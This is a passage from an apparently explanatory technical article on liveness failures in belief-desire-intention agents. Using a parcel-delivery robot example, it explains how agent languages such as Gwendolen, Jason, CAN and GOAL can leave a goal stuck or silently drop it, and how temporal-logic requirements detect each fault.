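# Liveness failures in goal-directed agents: goals that are dropped or never achieved, and how formal checks detect them

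## What a goal-directed agent is, and what liveness means

A liveness failure occurs when something that should eventually happen never does. Computer scientists developed the idea for systems whose processes wait for one another, where a request can sit in a queue forever even though no process has done anything forbidden. A goal-directed agent is a program that stores a description of what it should bring about and chooses its actions to achieve it. Its liveness failures take two forms. The agent may hold a goal it could achieve but never act on it, or it may drop a goal it hasn't achieved without telling anyone. Both can happen without the agent breaking a safety rule, so a check for forbidden behaviour can miss them.

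Formal verification is one way to find such failures. A developer states the requirement in logic, then uses a tool or a proof to check it against every way the program could behave. This works most directly on agents whose beliefs, goals and plans are explicit data, because the requirement can then refer to them by name.

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The most common design for such agents is belief-desire-intention (BDI). De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan trace it in *BDI Agent Architectures* to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 divided practical reasoning into deciding what to achieve and deciding how to achieve it. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, from the same year, was an early implementation. In these programs, beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures, though the terms come from everyday psychology.

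A belief is a piece of stored information. The notation B p means that the agent's stored information includes p, and p may be false: Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe an agent's beliefs as probably incomplete and possibly incorrect. A goal, G p, is a commitment to bring about p, held by an agent that does not yet believe p. The second half of that definition matters. Once the agent comes to believe that the parcel has arrived, it no longer has the goal of delivering it, even if the belief is wrong and the parcel is still in the van. (Some languages have a looser, procedural kind of goal, a commitment to carry out an activity, which a change of belief does not cancel.)

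A plan is a stored recipe for a goal or event. It has a trigger, which is the goal or event it answers; a guard, which is the condition on beliefs under which the agent may use it; and a body, which lists the steps. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, in *CAN-verify*, give a small example, an agent that arranges a trip to a conference. It has one plan:

`travel: own_car & driving_distance <- start_car; driving.`

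The trigger is the event `travel`. The guard requires two beliefs, that the agent owns a car and that the venue is within driving distance. The body is a sequence of two actions, and each action has a description of its own:

`start_car: car_functional <- <{engine_off}, {engine_on}>`

The agent can start the car only if it believes that the car works. Afterwards it deletes the belief that the engine is off and adds the belief that the engine is on. Similarly, `driving` requires `engine_on`, deletes `not_at_venue` and adds `at_venue`.

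The agent in the example initially believes only `at_home`, so the plan's guard fails. A plan is applicable when its guard holds now, so this one is not applicable even though it has the right trigger. The library has no other plan for travelling, so the agent has no plan it can use yet. If the agent gains the two missing beliefs, the plan can begin, but its first action cannot run unless the agent also believes that the car works, because a guard covers the start of a plan and not each step in it. If everything goes well, the agent ends up believing both `at_venue` and `at_home`, because no action deletes `at_home`.

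Programmers usually write all the plans beforehand. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, note that most BDI systems do not compute new plans as they run. A goal can therefore be achievable, meaning that some sequence of actions the agent could take would achieve it, even though the plan library contains no such sequence. For example, the conference agent might have a railway station next door but no plan for taking a train.

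An intention is a plan that the agent is carrying out, and it often grows into a stack of plans. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent has the goal of eating, and it has money but no food. The first step of its plan is a subgoal, going to the shop. The agent puts a plan for that subgoal on top of the eating plan and finishes it before it buys food, goes home and eats. Plans lower in the stack wait for the one on top, so a single subgoal that never finishes can keep the agent from achieving its original goal.

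### The reasoning cycle

A BDI agent runs a single loop indefinitely. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) sets out this loop as a series of algorithms. The conference agent, for example, might be running the loop when its sensors report that it has its own working car, with the engine off, and that the venue is within driving distance.

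The agent first perceives, then updates its beliefs by adding what it newly perceives and removing what it no longer perceives. Each change joins a queue of events that already contains `travel`. Next the agent selects one event, say `travel`. It collects the plans with a matching trigger, keeps those whose guards hold, and chooses one, which becomes a new intention. Last, it selects one of its intentions and runs a single step of it, here `start_car`. The loop then repeats, and the agent drives on a later pass.

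Bordini and colleagues leave all three choices in this cycle (which event, which applicable plan, which intention) to functions that the programmer supplies. The loop alone does not ensure that `travel` is ever selected. A selection function that always picks new sensor events first could leave it in the queue forever.

Several programming languages work in broadly this way. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes AgentSpeak, an abstract language by Rao, and Jason, its well-known Java implementation. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) uses Gwendolen because agents written in it can be verified by a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours. GOAL treats a goal as a state to reach, while Jason treats it as something to do. CAN extends AgentSpeak with goals that are states to reach.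 The languages also differ in what happens when no plan applies.

### Transition systems and runs

Verification requires a description of everything the agent might do. This is usually a transition system, which is a set of states with arrows from each state to the states that can come next. Each state includes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, along with the relevant facts about its surroundings. Each arrow represents one step, which is either an action by the agent or a change in its surroundings, such as a door shutting.

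A state has more than one arrow leaving it when more than one thing can happen next. Some of this branching comes from the agent's own choices. Xu and colleagues point out that the definition of a BDI language usually permits any applicable plan, whereas Gwendolen takes the first one, so the same plans can yield more arrows in one language than in another. The rest comes from the environment. Fisher and colleagues place the agent in an unrestricted environment, which means, roughly, that they do not assume events will suit the agent. This is cautious, but some of the resulting behaviour may be impossible in any real building or on any real road.

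A run, or trace, is one infinite sequence of states that the agent and its environment can produce through allowed transitions. The definition also covers programs that stop, because *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats their final state as repeating forever.

The conference trip can be modelled as a transition system with three states, *home*, *engine on* and *venue*, with an arrow from each to the next and one from *venue* to itself. The only run from *home* is *home*, *engine on*, *venue*, *venue*, and so on. Suppose we add an arrow from *home* to itself for a no-op, a step in which the agent does nothing and its beliefs and goals stay the same. The system still has three states, but it now has infinitely many runs, because the agent may leave at once, after any number of idle steps, or never. No test can finish the run in which the agent never leaves, but that run is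 visible in the diagram as the loop at *home*.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Informally, a safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property "states that something must happen". His examples were that a program never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it does stop (liveness).

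Alpern and Schneider made this exact eight years later. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states, those that count as acceptable, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Write σ for an infinite sequence, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence and β for any infinite one. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ not in P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any β.
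- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A run that violates a safety property does so by some identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness violation has no such point, because every finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

If a log of a delivery robot's first 10,000 steps shows a collision, the requirement "never hits a wall" is false, whatever the robot does afterwards. A log without a collision doesn't confirm the requirement, because the robot could still hit a wall later. The requirement "eventually delivers" is a liveness property. One delivery in the log confirms it, but no finite log can refute it, however long, because the robot could still deliver after the log ends. A finite log can neither confirm nor refute some other liveness properties, such as "makes progress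 infinitely often", because the robot could later stop making progress for good or start again.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, a log of 10,000 steps with no delivery is enough to show that an agent violated "delivers within 10,000 steps". A developer may well prefer a deadline where a sensible one exists, but often none does, because nobody can say how long the door will stay shut.

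In the definition of liveness, the continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that this robot could never produce. If the robot has erased its only delivery goal and nothing will ever give it another, its developer may know from the program, but not from the log, that no delivery is coming. To show that a liveness property fails, one has to reason about what the system can still do, which a transition system makes possible.

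Safety and liveness properties also require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness typically means finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of doors between the robot and the address.

### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic supplies symbols for statements about runs, and four are enough for most purposes.

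- □p, "always p": p holds in every state from now on. The fire exit is always clear.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state. The bus comes eventually, and a bus already at the stop counts.
- p U q, "p until q": p holds up to a state where q holds, and that state comes. The passenger waits at the stop until the bus arrives, and it does arrive.
- p W q, "p weak until q": the same, except that p may instead hold forever. A smoke alarm stays silent until there is smoke, and in a lucky house it stays silent for good.

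Many textbooks use the letters G and F for the first two; the square and the diamond leave G free for goals.

"Eventually p" fails on exactly those runs where "always not p" holds, so a counterexample to ◇delivered must be an entire endless run without a delivery. The operators also combine. □◇p means that p holds again and again without end, as when a lift keeps returning to the ground floor, and ◇□p means that from some point on p holds permanently. □(p → ◇q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later, as when every letter gets an answer, but without a deadline.

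The operator U adds a liveness property to W, since p U q holds exactly when p W q and ◇q both hold. The first is a safety property, because a finite log can show p becoming false before q has held, and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. S is a safety property. Let L contain the runs in P and all the runs outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into a run in L. If a beginning has no continuation in P, then every run that extends it is outside S and therefore in L. The only runs in both S and L are those in P.

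Safety properties alone are a weak guarantee for an agent with a job to do. Suppose a delivery robot's specification contains only prohibitions: □¬(drives into a wall), □¬(opens a parcel), □¬(enters a flat uninvited). A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies all of them, and would satisfy any others added to the list, because it performs no actions. The same is true of Lamport's example of two processes sharing a buffer. He proves that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer, but both statements would remain true if the producer never sent anything.

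A robot that does nothing can still violate some safety properties. It will eventually break "the battery never runs flat", and it will miss any deadline. But a requirement that only forbids actions can be met both by a robot that delivers its parcels and by one that stands in front of a shut door forever. To rule out the second robot, the specification must require something to happen, such as ◇delivered.

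## How a goal comes to be kept but never pursued, or dropped unachieved

### The parcel robot

A robot has one parcel to deliver to a flat, and it normally goes in through the front door of the building. Its goal is d, "the parcel is delivered". The program contains a single plan for this goal, written here like the plan for the conference trip:

`deliver: door_open <- hand_over.`

The plan's guard is the belief that the front door is open. In its one action, the robot goes in, hands over the parcel and adds the belief that it has done so. The building also has a side entrance, which is always unlocked and wide enough for the robot, but no plan in the library uses it.

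Four states are enough to describe what can happen:

- s0: the door is open and the robot holds the goal.
- s1: the robot has delivered the parcel and believes so, and the door is open.
- s2: the door is shut and the robot holds the goal.
- s3: the door is shut, the goal is gone and the parcel is undelivered.

The robot starts in s0. It may deliver (s0→s1), after which nothing more happens (s1→s1). Or the door may shut before the robot gets there (s0→s2). All versions of the robot share these three arrows and differ only in what happens after the door shuts.

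Version A adds the arrow s2→s2. Suppose the door shuts just before the robot acts. On its next pass through the reasoning cycle, the robot perceives the change and removes the belief `door_open`. The event `deliver` is still unhandled, so the interpreter selects it and finds one plan with a matching trigger, but the plan's guard fails. With no applicable plan and no intention to advance, the pass is a no-op that leaves the robot's beliefs and goals unchanged. Every later pass starts from the same beliefs and ends the same way. The run is s0, s2, s2, s2, … forever, and the robot holds G d throughout.

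No single step of this run looks like a malfunction. The guard is sensible, since a robot shouldn't drive at a shut door, and the interpreter applies it correctly each time.

Version B replaces that arrow with two others, s2→s3 and s3→s3. It runs as before until the set of plans is empty, but then its interpreter discards the goal. In s3 the robot has neither G d nor B d, so it is no longer committed to delivering the parcel and doesn't believe it has delivered it. If the interpreter leaves no record and sends no report, this is a silent drop.

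The parcel never comes in either version, so the customer can't tell them apart, but a maintainer can by checking the list of open goals. In s2 the list still contains d. In s3 it is empty, as it is in s1 after a successful delivery, and only the missing belief shows that something went wrong. The versions would also respond differently if somebody opened the door the next morning (a possibility that version C, in a later section, adds to the model). Robot A would have a goal and a plan that applies to it, while robot B would have the plan but no goal to use it for.

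In s2 the goal is achievable but inapplicable. The building and the actions the robot can take determine whether it is achievable, while the program and the robot's current beliefs determine whether it is applicable, so either can change without the other. If the landlord bricks up the side entrance, d stops being achievable in s2 even though the program is the same. If the programmer adds a plan for the side entrance, as version D in effect does, the goal becomes applicable in s2 without any change to the building.

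A transition system derived from the program shows only what the program will do. Version A has no arrow from s2 to s1, so searching it can establish that the parcel never arrives after the door shuts, but not that it could have arrived. Establishing that requires another source, such as a second model in which the robot may take any action it is capable of. The interpreter is similarly limited. It can compute only that no plan applies, which could mean that the goal is impossible, that the plan library has a gap, or that the door will open again in a minute. Language designers therefore have to choose one response for all three cases.

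### What each language does when no plan applies

Gwendolen's achieve goals behave much like version A. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that an agent with such a goal must keep attempting the associated plans, if they are applicable, until it acquires the desired belief. If no plan is applicable, a robot may attempt nothing.

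*Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) describes how an agent keeps or drops a goal. An intention is a stack of rows, each pairing an event with a step to perform. When the agent commits to an achieve goal that it doesn't yet believe, the interpreter adds a row for that goal on top, marked as having no plan yet, and keeps the row whose step was to adopt the goal underneath. If a plan finishes and the agent still doesn't believe the goal, the interpreter returns to the row underneath and posts the goal again. Gwendolen also has perform goals, which are procedural. For these, the interpreter replaces the row underneath with an empty step, so the agent tries only once, whatever the result. A robot with a perform goal of delivering a parcel could ring the bell, wait, finish its plan and move on with the parcel still on board.

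If no plan applies to a goal, the interpreter turns it into what Dennis calls a "problem goal". The agent can respond by suspending the intention until its beliefs change and some plan becomes applicable. The parcel robot would then behave like version A, except that it may also go to sleep. Once all its intentions are empty or suspended, the interpreter sets a flag and the scheduler stops running the agent, perhaps until new perceptions arrive, which never happens if the door stays shut and nothing else changes.

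Gwendolen treats news of a gained or lost belief differently. If no plan applies, the interpreter deletes the row and continues, on the grounds that such news seldom needs a response. But an agent can also receive a job this way. In a rescue example from Dennis and colleagues, a searching robot tells a lifting robot where it has found somebody under the rubble. The lifting robot adds this as a belief, which triggers a plan that creates the goal of freeing the person. The plan's guard is always true. If the guard had been narrower, and false when the message came, the interpreter would have ignored the news and the lifting robot would never have had the goal.

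AgentSpeak originally behaved like version B. Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* explains that when an event had no applicable plan, the old rule discarded the whole intention, including every goal in its stack. A missing plan for a minor subgoal could therefore remove the top-level goal as well.

Jason replaced this rule. A goal with no applicable plan now produces a failure event, written `-!deliver` for the parcel robot, which contains the stuck intention. A failed action, such as a move blocked by an obstacle, has the same effect. The programmer can write a plan for the failure event that undoes earlier steps, tries again or sends a message. If the library contains no such plan, the interpreter discards both the event and the intention. It also does this if the failure plan itself fails, because Jason doesn't post a failure event for a failure plan.

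So a Jason programmer who writes no failure plan still gets version B. Bordini and Hübner regard it as a useful convention that leaving out the failure plan means the programmer doesn't want the agent to try again. That is sometimes the reason, but the programmer may also never have thought about a shut door, and the interpreter can't distinguish the two cases. The formal rule produces no message when it discards the intention. A particular implementation may print a warning, but the language doesn't require one.

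Jason also has actions that remove goals deliberately. The action `.drop_desire(g)` removes the goal g without generating a failure event, so a failure plan for g never runs. It also removes every intention that has g anywhere in its stack. Suppose that delivering the parcel includes the subgoal `at_door`. If an unrelated tidying-up plan calls `.drop_desire(at_door)`, the agent drops the whole delivery. The action `.drop_intention(g)` removes the same intentions but leaves in place a goal that is still waiting for its first plan. A more careful programmer would use `.fail_goal(g)`, which makes the plans for g fail so that the failure plan can run. The action `.succeed_goal(g)` abandons the remaining work on g and continues as if the agent had achieved it. It doesn't check whether the agent believes g, so a mistaken call lets the rest of a plan proceed as though the parcel had arrived.

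In CAN, the same plan library can produce either version of the robot. The statement `goal(success, event, failure)` makes the agent pursue the success condition through the event. It succeeds when the agent believes the success condition, fails when the agent believes the failure condition, and retries while neither holds. Xu and colleagues use it for a robot that patrols a two-storey building, with the constant `false` as the failure condition, so the robot can never give up the goal.

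*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) presents CANPLAN2, a revised language with an explicit rule for intentions that cannot take a step. The rule removes such an intention unless it contains an active goal of the `goal(…)` kind. Under this rule, three ways of programming the parcel robot have the following outcomes.

- With `goal(delivered, deliver, false)`, the robot gets stuck when the door shuts, but the rule doesn't apply and the intention stays. This is version A.
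- With the plain event `deliver`, the rule applies and the intention disappears. This is version B.
- With `goal(delivered, deliver, door_shut)`, the goal fails as soon as the robot believes that the door is shut, and the rule then removes what is left. This is version B again, now because the programmer equated a shut door with an impossible delivery.

The rule also removes intentions that have finished successfully, so it treats a stuck job written as a plain event the same way as a completed one. CANPLAN2 has a safeguard when goals are adopted, since an agent adopts a declarative goal only if it has a relevant plan for it. This doesn't help the parcel robot, because a plan is relevant if its trigger matches, whatever its guard requires.

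GOAL does without a plan library. A GOAL agent has a set of conditional actions, each consisting of a condition on beliefs and goals and an action to perform when the condition holds. The parcel robot would have just one:

`B(door_open) ∧ G(delivered) → do(hand_over)`

A conditional action is enabled when its condition holds and the agent can execute the action in its current state. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues) defines a trace as an infinite sequence s₀, b₀, s₁, b₁, s₂, … in which each s is a mental state (the agent's beliefs and goals) and each b is the conditional action selected in that state. For every i, either performing bᵢ leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, or bᵢ is not enabled in sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ is the same as sᵢ. Selecting an action that is not enabled is therefore treated as a no-op, not an error.

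In this definition, beliefs change only through the agent's own actions, so the robot has to start with the door shut. It then has exactly one trace, in which it selects its only conditional action forever and skips it every time. This trace satisfies the fairness assumption in the definition of GOAL, which requires the agent to select every action infinitely often. Fairness therefore does not ensure delivery if delivery is never enabled.

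A GOAL agent removes a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal or when it performs the action `drop`. `drop(φ)` removes every goal that entails φ, so `drop(delivered)` also removes the goal "delivered and signed for", and `drop(true)` removes every goal. Unlike `hand_over`, `drop` is enabled in every state. Adding a conditional action that drops the goal when the door is shut turns version A into version B.

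### Commitment strategies

All these rules specify when an agent may give up a goal. Agent theorists call a general rule of this kind a commitment strategy, and Sardina and Padgham distinguish three. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops a goal it considers impossible. An open-minded agent also drops a goal when the reason for having it no longer holds.

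GOAL agents use blind commitment by default, meaning they keep a goal until they believe they have achieved it. This can leave an agent with a goal that it never drops and never achieves. A delivery robot waiting at a shut door would stay there for as long as the door remained shut, even after the landlord had bricked up the side entrance and made the delivery impossible.

Single-minded commitment avoids that waste if the agent can recognise an impossible goal, which is hard. In CAN, the programmer supplies a failure condition as the test. If the condition is too broad, like `door_shut`, the robot gives up an achievable goal. If it never becomes true, a single-minded agent behaves like a blindly committed one. CANPLAN2 also has a `Plan` construct, which searches for a complete way to carry out a task before acting and fails if there is none. But it searches the same plan library, so for the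 parcel robot in s2 it would find no solution, and the robot would abandon the goal even though the side entrance is a few metres away.

Open-mindedness helps when a customer cancels an order, since a blindly committed robot would deliver the parcel anyway. Its weakness is that the goal depends on more beliefs. Suppose a robot has the goal of delivering a parcel because it believes that a customer is waiting. If housekeeping code deletes that belief after an hour, the robot drops the goal even though the customer is still there.

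Deciding whether to keep or drop a goal is harder when the goal serves another goal. Sardina and Padgham illustrate this with an agent that wants to quench her thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. At the shop she finds that the soda has sold out but bottled water is available. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole intention, including the goal of quenching her thirst, because its current step has become impossible. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda. The sensible course is to drop the subgoal of buying soda, keep the goal of quenching her thirst, and buy water.

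CANPLAN2 gets this result by changing two rules. In CAN, a goal whose current plan was stuck or finished would restart while neither its success nor its failure condition held, so the agent could keep reopening the search for soda. In CANPLAN2, a stuck goal restarts only if that gives the agent something different to do. Otherwise it stays stuck, and the agent can turn to another plan for the goal above it, here the plan to buy water. Under the second change, the agent drops its current approach only if an alternative is applicable now. If none is, it waits, because there is little point in abandoning an approach when nothing better is available. The agent also tries all the alternatives for its subgoals before it reconsiders the goal above them.

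Sardina and Padgham call the resulting strategy flexible single-minded. It lies between the single-minded and open-minded strategies. They prove that a CANPLAN2 agent can drop a declarative goal for only a few reasons. The agent may believe that it has achieved the goal or that the goal's failure condition holds. It can also drop a subgoal because a higher goal has succeeded or failed, because it has found another way to achieve a higher goal, or because lookahead planning for a higher goal has found no solution.

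The top-level goal `goal(delivered, deliver, false)` has no goal above it and its failure condition is never true, so the theorem implies that it can disappear only if the robot believes that it has delivered the parcel. This rules out version B but not version A, because the theorem restricts when a goal may disappear and doesn't require the agent to achieve anything. In the terms of the previous section, it is a safety property, and a robot that waits forever satisfies it. The soda example ends well because the shop has water and the agent has a plan for buying it, whereas the parcel robot has no second plan at any level.

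### The life cycle of a goal

A different way to find where goals get lost is to follow one from adoption to removal. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, describe the stages. A goal is pending when the agent has adopted it but hasn't started on it, active while the agent pursues it, and suspended while the agent has put it aside and may return to it. It ends when it succeeds or fails, or when the agent drops or aborts it. (A fourth state, waiting, is for maintenance goals such as keeping a battery charged, where the agent acts only when the condition fails or seems about to fail.)

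Their example is a team of three rescue robots, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, which search for survivors of an air crash and have batteries that last four hours. Alpha's main goal is to search its assigned area. It suspends this goal when it finds a survivor with a broken leg, calls Bravo to help carry the survivor to the base, and then resumes the search. Later it sets off to help Bravo with another survivor, but takes too long, and Bravo reports that the survivor is already at the base. Alpha aborts the goal of helping and goes back to searching. After a call from Charlie, it has 30 minutes of battery left and expects to need at least 15 to reach its area, so it recharges before going back to finish the search.

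In this story, Alpha resumes the search goal after every interruption because something always prompts it to. Without that prompt, the goal can stay suspended indefinitely. This is a harder-to-see form of version A, because the agent may look productive while it works on other goals. A plan that waits for a condition has the same weakness unless the programmer adds a second plan to detect that the condition will never be met.

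An agent can ignore or remove a pending goal before acting on it. The selection function in the previous section's example always picks new sensor events first, and Jason's `.drop_desire` removes goals at this stage too. Even a goal with a plan makes progress only if the interpreter keeps choosing it. By default, Gwendolen takes the most recent intention that isn't suspended, so a steady supply of new intentions could leave an old delivery waiting.

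What happens to an active goal depends largely on its type. In the scheme of Thangarajah and colleagues, a perform goal succeeds when one of its plans runs to completion. An achieve goal has a success condition, which the agent checks during and after the plan. If the plan completes and the condition is still false, the agent looks for a plan again. Suppose the robot leaves the parcel with a neighbour who later returns it to the van. The robot has finished if delivery is a perform goal, but the goal remains open if it is an achieve goal whose success condition is the recipient's signature.

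The published diagram of the life cycle uses one symbol for all four endings, so success and abandonment look the same. That is reasonable in a summary diagram, but a log that recorded only that a goal had ended would be useless for finding silent drops, because s1 and s3 would produce the same entry. Thangarajah and colleagues leave failure handling and exceptions out of their account.

### Stale beliefs, unreachable conditions and mutual waiting

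So far the robot's beliefs about the door have been correct, but they can be wrong. Suppose the door shuts and then opens again, but the robot still believes that it is shut. The guard tests the belief, not the door, so the only plan remains inapplicable. Sardina and Padgham point out that CAN and its first successor, CANPLAN, had no direct belief updates from sensors, so only plans could change what the agent believed. Under those rules the robot can get stuck, because it has to run a plan to learn that the door is open but can't run its only plan until it believes that the door is open.

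CANPLAN2 adds sensor updates to every cycle, even when no intention can move, so a stuck agent still perceives. However, the formal definition models the environment as a function from the actions the agent has performed so far to the events that reach it. Taken literally, this means an idle agent keeps receiving the same events. The definition therefore can't represent a door that reopens while the robot stands idle, and in a proof based on it, the robot would be stuck forever even if someone opens the door every morning.

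The robot can also make the opposite mistake and believe that the door is open when it is shut. Its plan then applies, so it sets off, fails and tries again. With an achieve goal, it may do this forever. The steps are not no-ops, because the robot keeps moving, but the parcel gets no closer to its destination. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this problem in the agent language they designed. Its restart rule assumes that when a plan's guard holds, there is good reason to expect the plan to work. If plans are always executable but never achieve the goal, the agent is still overcommitted.

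A false belief in success is worse, because it makes the agent drop the goal under all three commitment strategies and nothing in the agent looks unusual. Dennis and colleagues have to assume that a searching robot's sensors and motors work correctly in order to prove that it finds a stationary person and doesn't just believe it has. They state these assumptions separately from what they verify about the agent's reasoning.

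Sometimes the agent works properly but its success condition never becomes true. The lifting robot in the rescue example keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. Dennis and colleagues could not verify that it would eventually believe the person to be free, because nothing guarantees that the sensors will ever report this. They could verify that it would eventually either form the intention to free the person or believe the person free. To verify a rescue, they also had to assume that a robot with this intention eventually comes to believe that the rubble is clear. Similarly, if a delivery robot needs an electronic signature and the signature pad breaks, the robot keeps the goal of delivering the parcel even if the recipient already has it.

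A small omission in the initial beliefs can have the same effect. The patrol robot from Xu and colleagues must make sure floor 1 is clean before inspecting it. Its program has separate beliefs, `F1_clean` and `F1_dirty`, and the plan for vacuuming floor 1 requires `F1_dirty`. In the published example, the robot starts on floor 1 with that belief, and the patrol always succeeds. If we delete `F1_dirty` from the initial beliefs without adding `F1_clean`, the robot has no belief about whether the floor is clean or dirty, and the program has no plan for that case. The success condition is not true and the failure condition is `false`, so the robot never leaves floor 1.

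In a system with several agents, an agent may have a goal that it can achieve only if another agent acts. The searching and lifting robots both have correct programs, but the lifting robot does nothing until it receives a message. If the message is lost, the searching robot believes it has done its part, and the lifting robot has no goal to pursue. The proof that the team succeeds therefore includes the assumption that every message sent is eventually received.

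Agents can also get stuck waiting for each other. In the air-crash scenario, it takes two robots to carry a survivor with a broken leg. Alpha and Bravo could each find such a survivor at the same moment and call the other for help, while each follows a rule to stay with its survivor until help comes. Charlie could resolve this by helping either of them, but if Charlie is out of contact, both wait until their batteries force them back to base. Each robot's plan is reasonable, and each could achieve its goal if the other gave way. Two tasks inside a single agent can block each other in the same way. In a drone program by Xu and colleagues, one task takes the memory, the other takes the storage, and each then needs what the other has taken.

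## Writing the requirement: eventually-properties about beliefs and goals

After the door shuts, version A of the parcel robot keeps its goal forever, while version B drops it. A developer wants at least one requirement that both versions violate, and preferably others that show which fault is present.

Two facts about each state are enough to write such requirements: whether the robot has the goal of delivering the parcel (G d) and whether it believes it has delivered it (B d). The robot has only the goal in s0 and s2, only the belief in s1, and neither in s3. Each version has two runs from s0. In one, the robot delivers the parcel. In the other, the door shuts, after which version A stays in s2 and version B goes on to s3.

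A requirement fails if even one run violates it, so a requirement and its opposite can both fail. On version A, ◇B d fails because the door may shut, and □¬B d fails because the robot may deliver.

### Four formulas

The simplest requirement is that the robot eventually believes it has delivered the parcel:

(1) ◇B d

Both versions break it, because B d is false in s2 and s3 and neither version ever leaves those states for s1. Formula (1) suits a robot that starts with a single job. A robot that receives orders through the day needs a requirement that applies whenever it has a goal:

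(2) □(G d → ◇B d)

Both versions break this too, because the robot has the goal in s0 and the belief may never follow. Formula (2) is close to what people usually want to know about an agent. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example of a typical question: will an agent with a goal g and certain current beliefs eventually believe g?

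A developer who suspects that goals get stuck might instead write that the robot holds no goal forever:

(3) □(G d → ◇¬G d)

Version A breaks this, because it stays in s2 with its goal. Version B satisfies it, because the goal is gone in s3. Formula (3) therefore misses the silent drop completely, and discarding every goal at once would be an easy way to satisfy it. The opposite concern is that the robot drops a goal before achieving it:

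(4) □(G d → (G d W B d))

The robot must keep the goal until it believes it has delivered, or keep it forever if it never believes this. Version A satisfies this requirement by waiting. Version B violates it at s3, where the robot has dropped the goal without believing it has delivered.

| Requirement | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| (1) ◇B d | fails | fails |
| (2) □(G d → ◇B d) | fails | fails |
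| (3) □(G d → ◇¬G d), no goal is held forever | fails | holds |
| (4) □(G d → (G d W B d)), no goal is dropped unachieved | holds | fails |

The two versions' faults also require different evidence. The finite path s0, s2, s3 refutes (4), so (4) is a safety property and a log of three states can expose version B's fault. Formula (3) is a liveness property, and only the whole infinite run s0, s2, s2, … refutes it, so exposing version A's fault requires a tool that can find infinite runs.

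Formulas (3) and (4) together imply (2). Suppose a run satisfies both, and G d holds in some state on it. By (4), either G d holds forever from that state on, or B d eventually holds. Formula (3) rules out the first case, so B d eventually holds. This applies to every state in which G d holds, so the run satisfies (2).

The converse holds only in part. Formula (2) implies (3), because an agent that believes d no longer has the goal, but it does not imply (4). Suppose a robot drops the goal, and the next day a neighbour carries the parcel upstairs and tells the robot. The robot then believes d, which satisfies (2), but it dropped the goal before it believed d, which violates (4). To require both persistence and success, a developer can combine (3) and (4) into □(G d → (G d U B d)), with the strong "until". Checking them separately is often more useful, because the developer can identify the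 fault from which formula fails.

### Allowing an honest drop

Sometimes giving up is right. If the landlord has bricked up the side entrance and locked the front door for good, no robot with accurate beliefs can satisfy (2). A fairer requirement accepts two endings: the robot achieves the goal, or it believes the goal impossible and reports this. Write x for "the delivery is impossible" and r for "the robot has reported that it is impossible". Then:

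(5) □(G d → ◇(B d ∨ (B x ∧ r)))

Versions A and B both violate (5), since neither ever forms the belief or sends the report. A robot would satisfy (5) if it tried every entrance, concluded that it couldn't get in, told the depot and then deleted the goal.

Formula (5) still lets the robot delete the goal on Monday and report it on Friday. If the report has to come first, the developer can change (4) in the same way, to □(G d → (G d W (B d ∨ (B x ∧ r)))). The new formula and (3) together imply (5), by the same proof with the longer condition in place of B d.

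Most of this requirement is older than the tools that check it. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque set out to make explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes the "fanatically committed" agent of that theory, which keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. This is the single-minded agent of the previous section, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The report in (5) is an extra condition, which matters when someone else is relying on the job being done.

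The operator U has two meanings in this literature. Rao and Georgeff define it as weak until, so in their notation an agent may keep a goal "until" success and never succeed. Most model checkers use U for strong until, which requires that success eventually occur. A developer who copies a formula from Rao and Georgeff's notation into one of these model checkers can change a safety property into a much stronger requirement without noticing.

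The robot could also satisfy formula (5) by concluding from every shut door that the delivery is impossible, reporting that and going home, even though the side entrance is open. To exclude this, the developer has to require that B x be true only when x is true, but the program alone doesn't determine whether x is true.

### The languages in use

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for agent programs, has a property language in which a developer can write B, G and U much as they appear here, along with operators for intentions, actions and facts about the environment. An earlier language, a simplified BDI logic for AgentSpeak, has a similar set. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues designed it in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* so that a program could translate its formulas into ordinary temporal logic, which existing model checkers accept. Both languages define each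 operator by a lookup in the agent's data.

| | AJPF | Logic for AgentSpeak |
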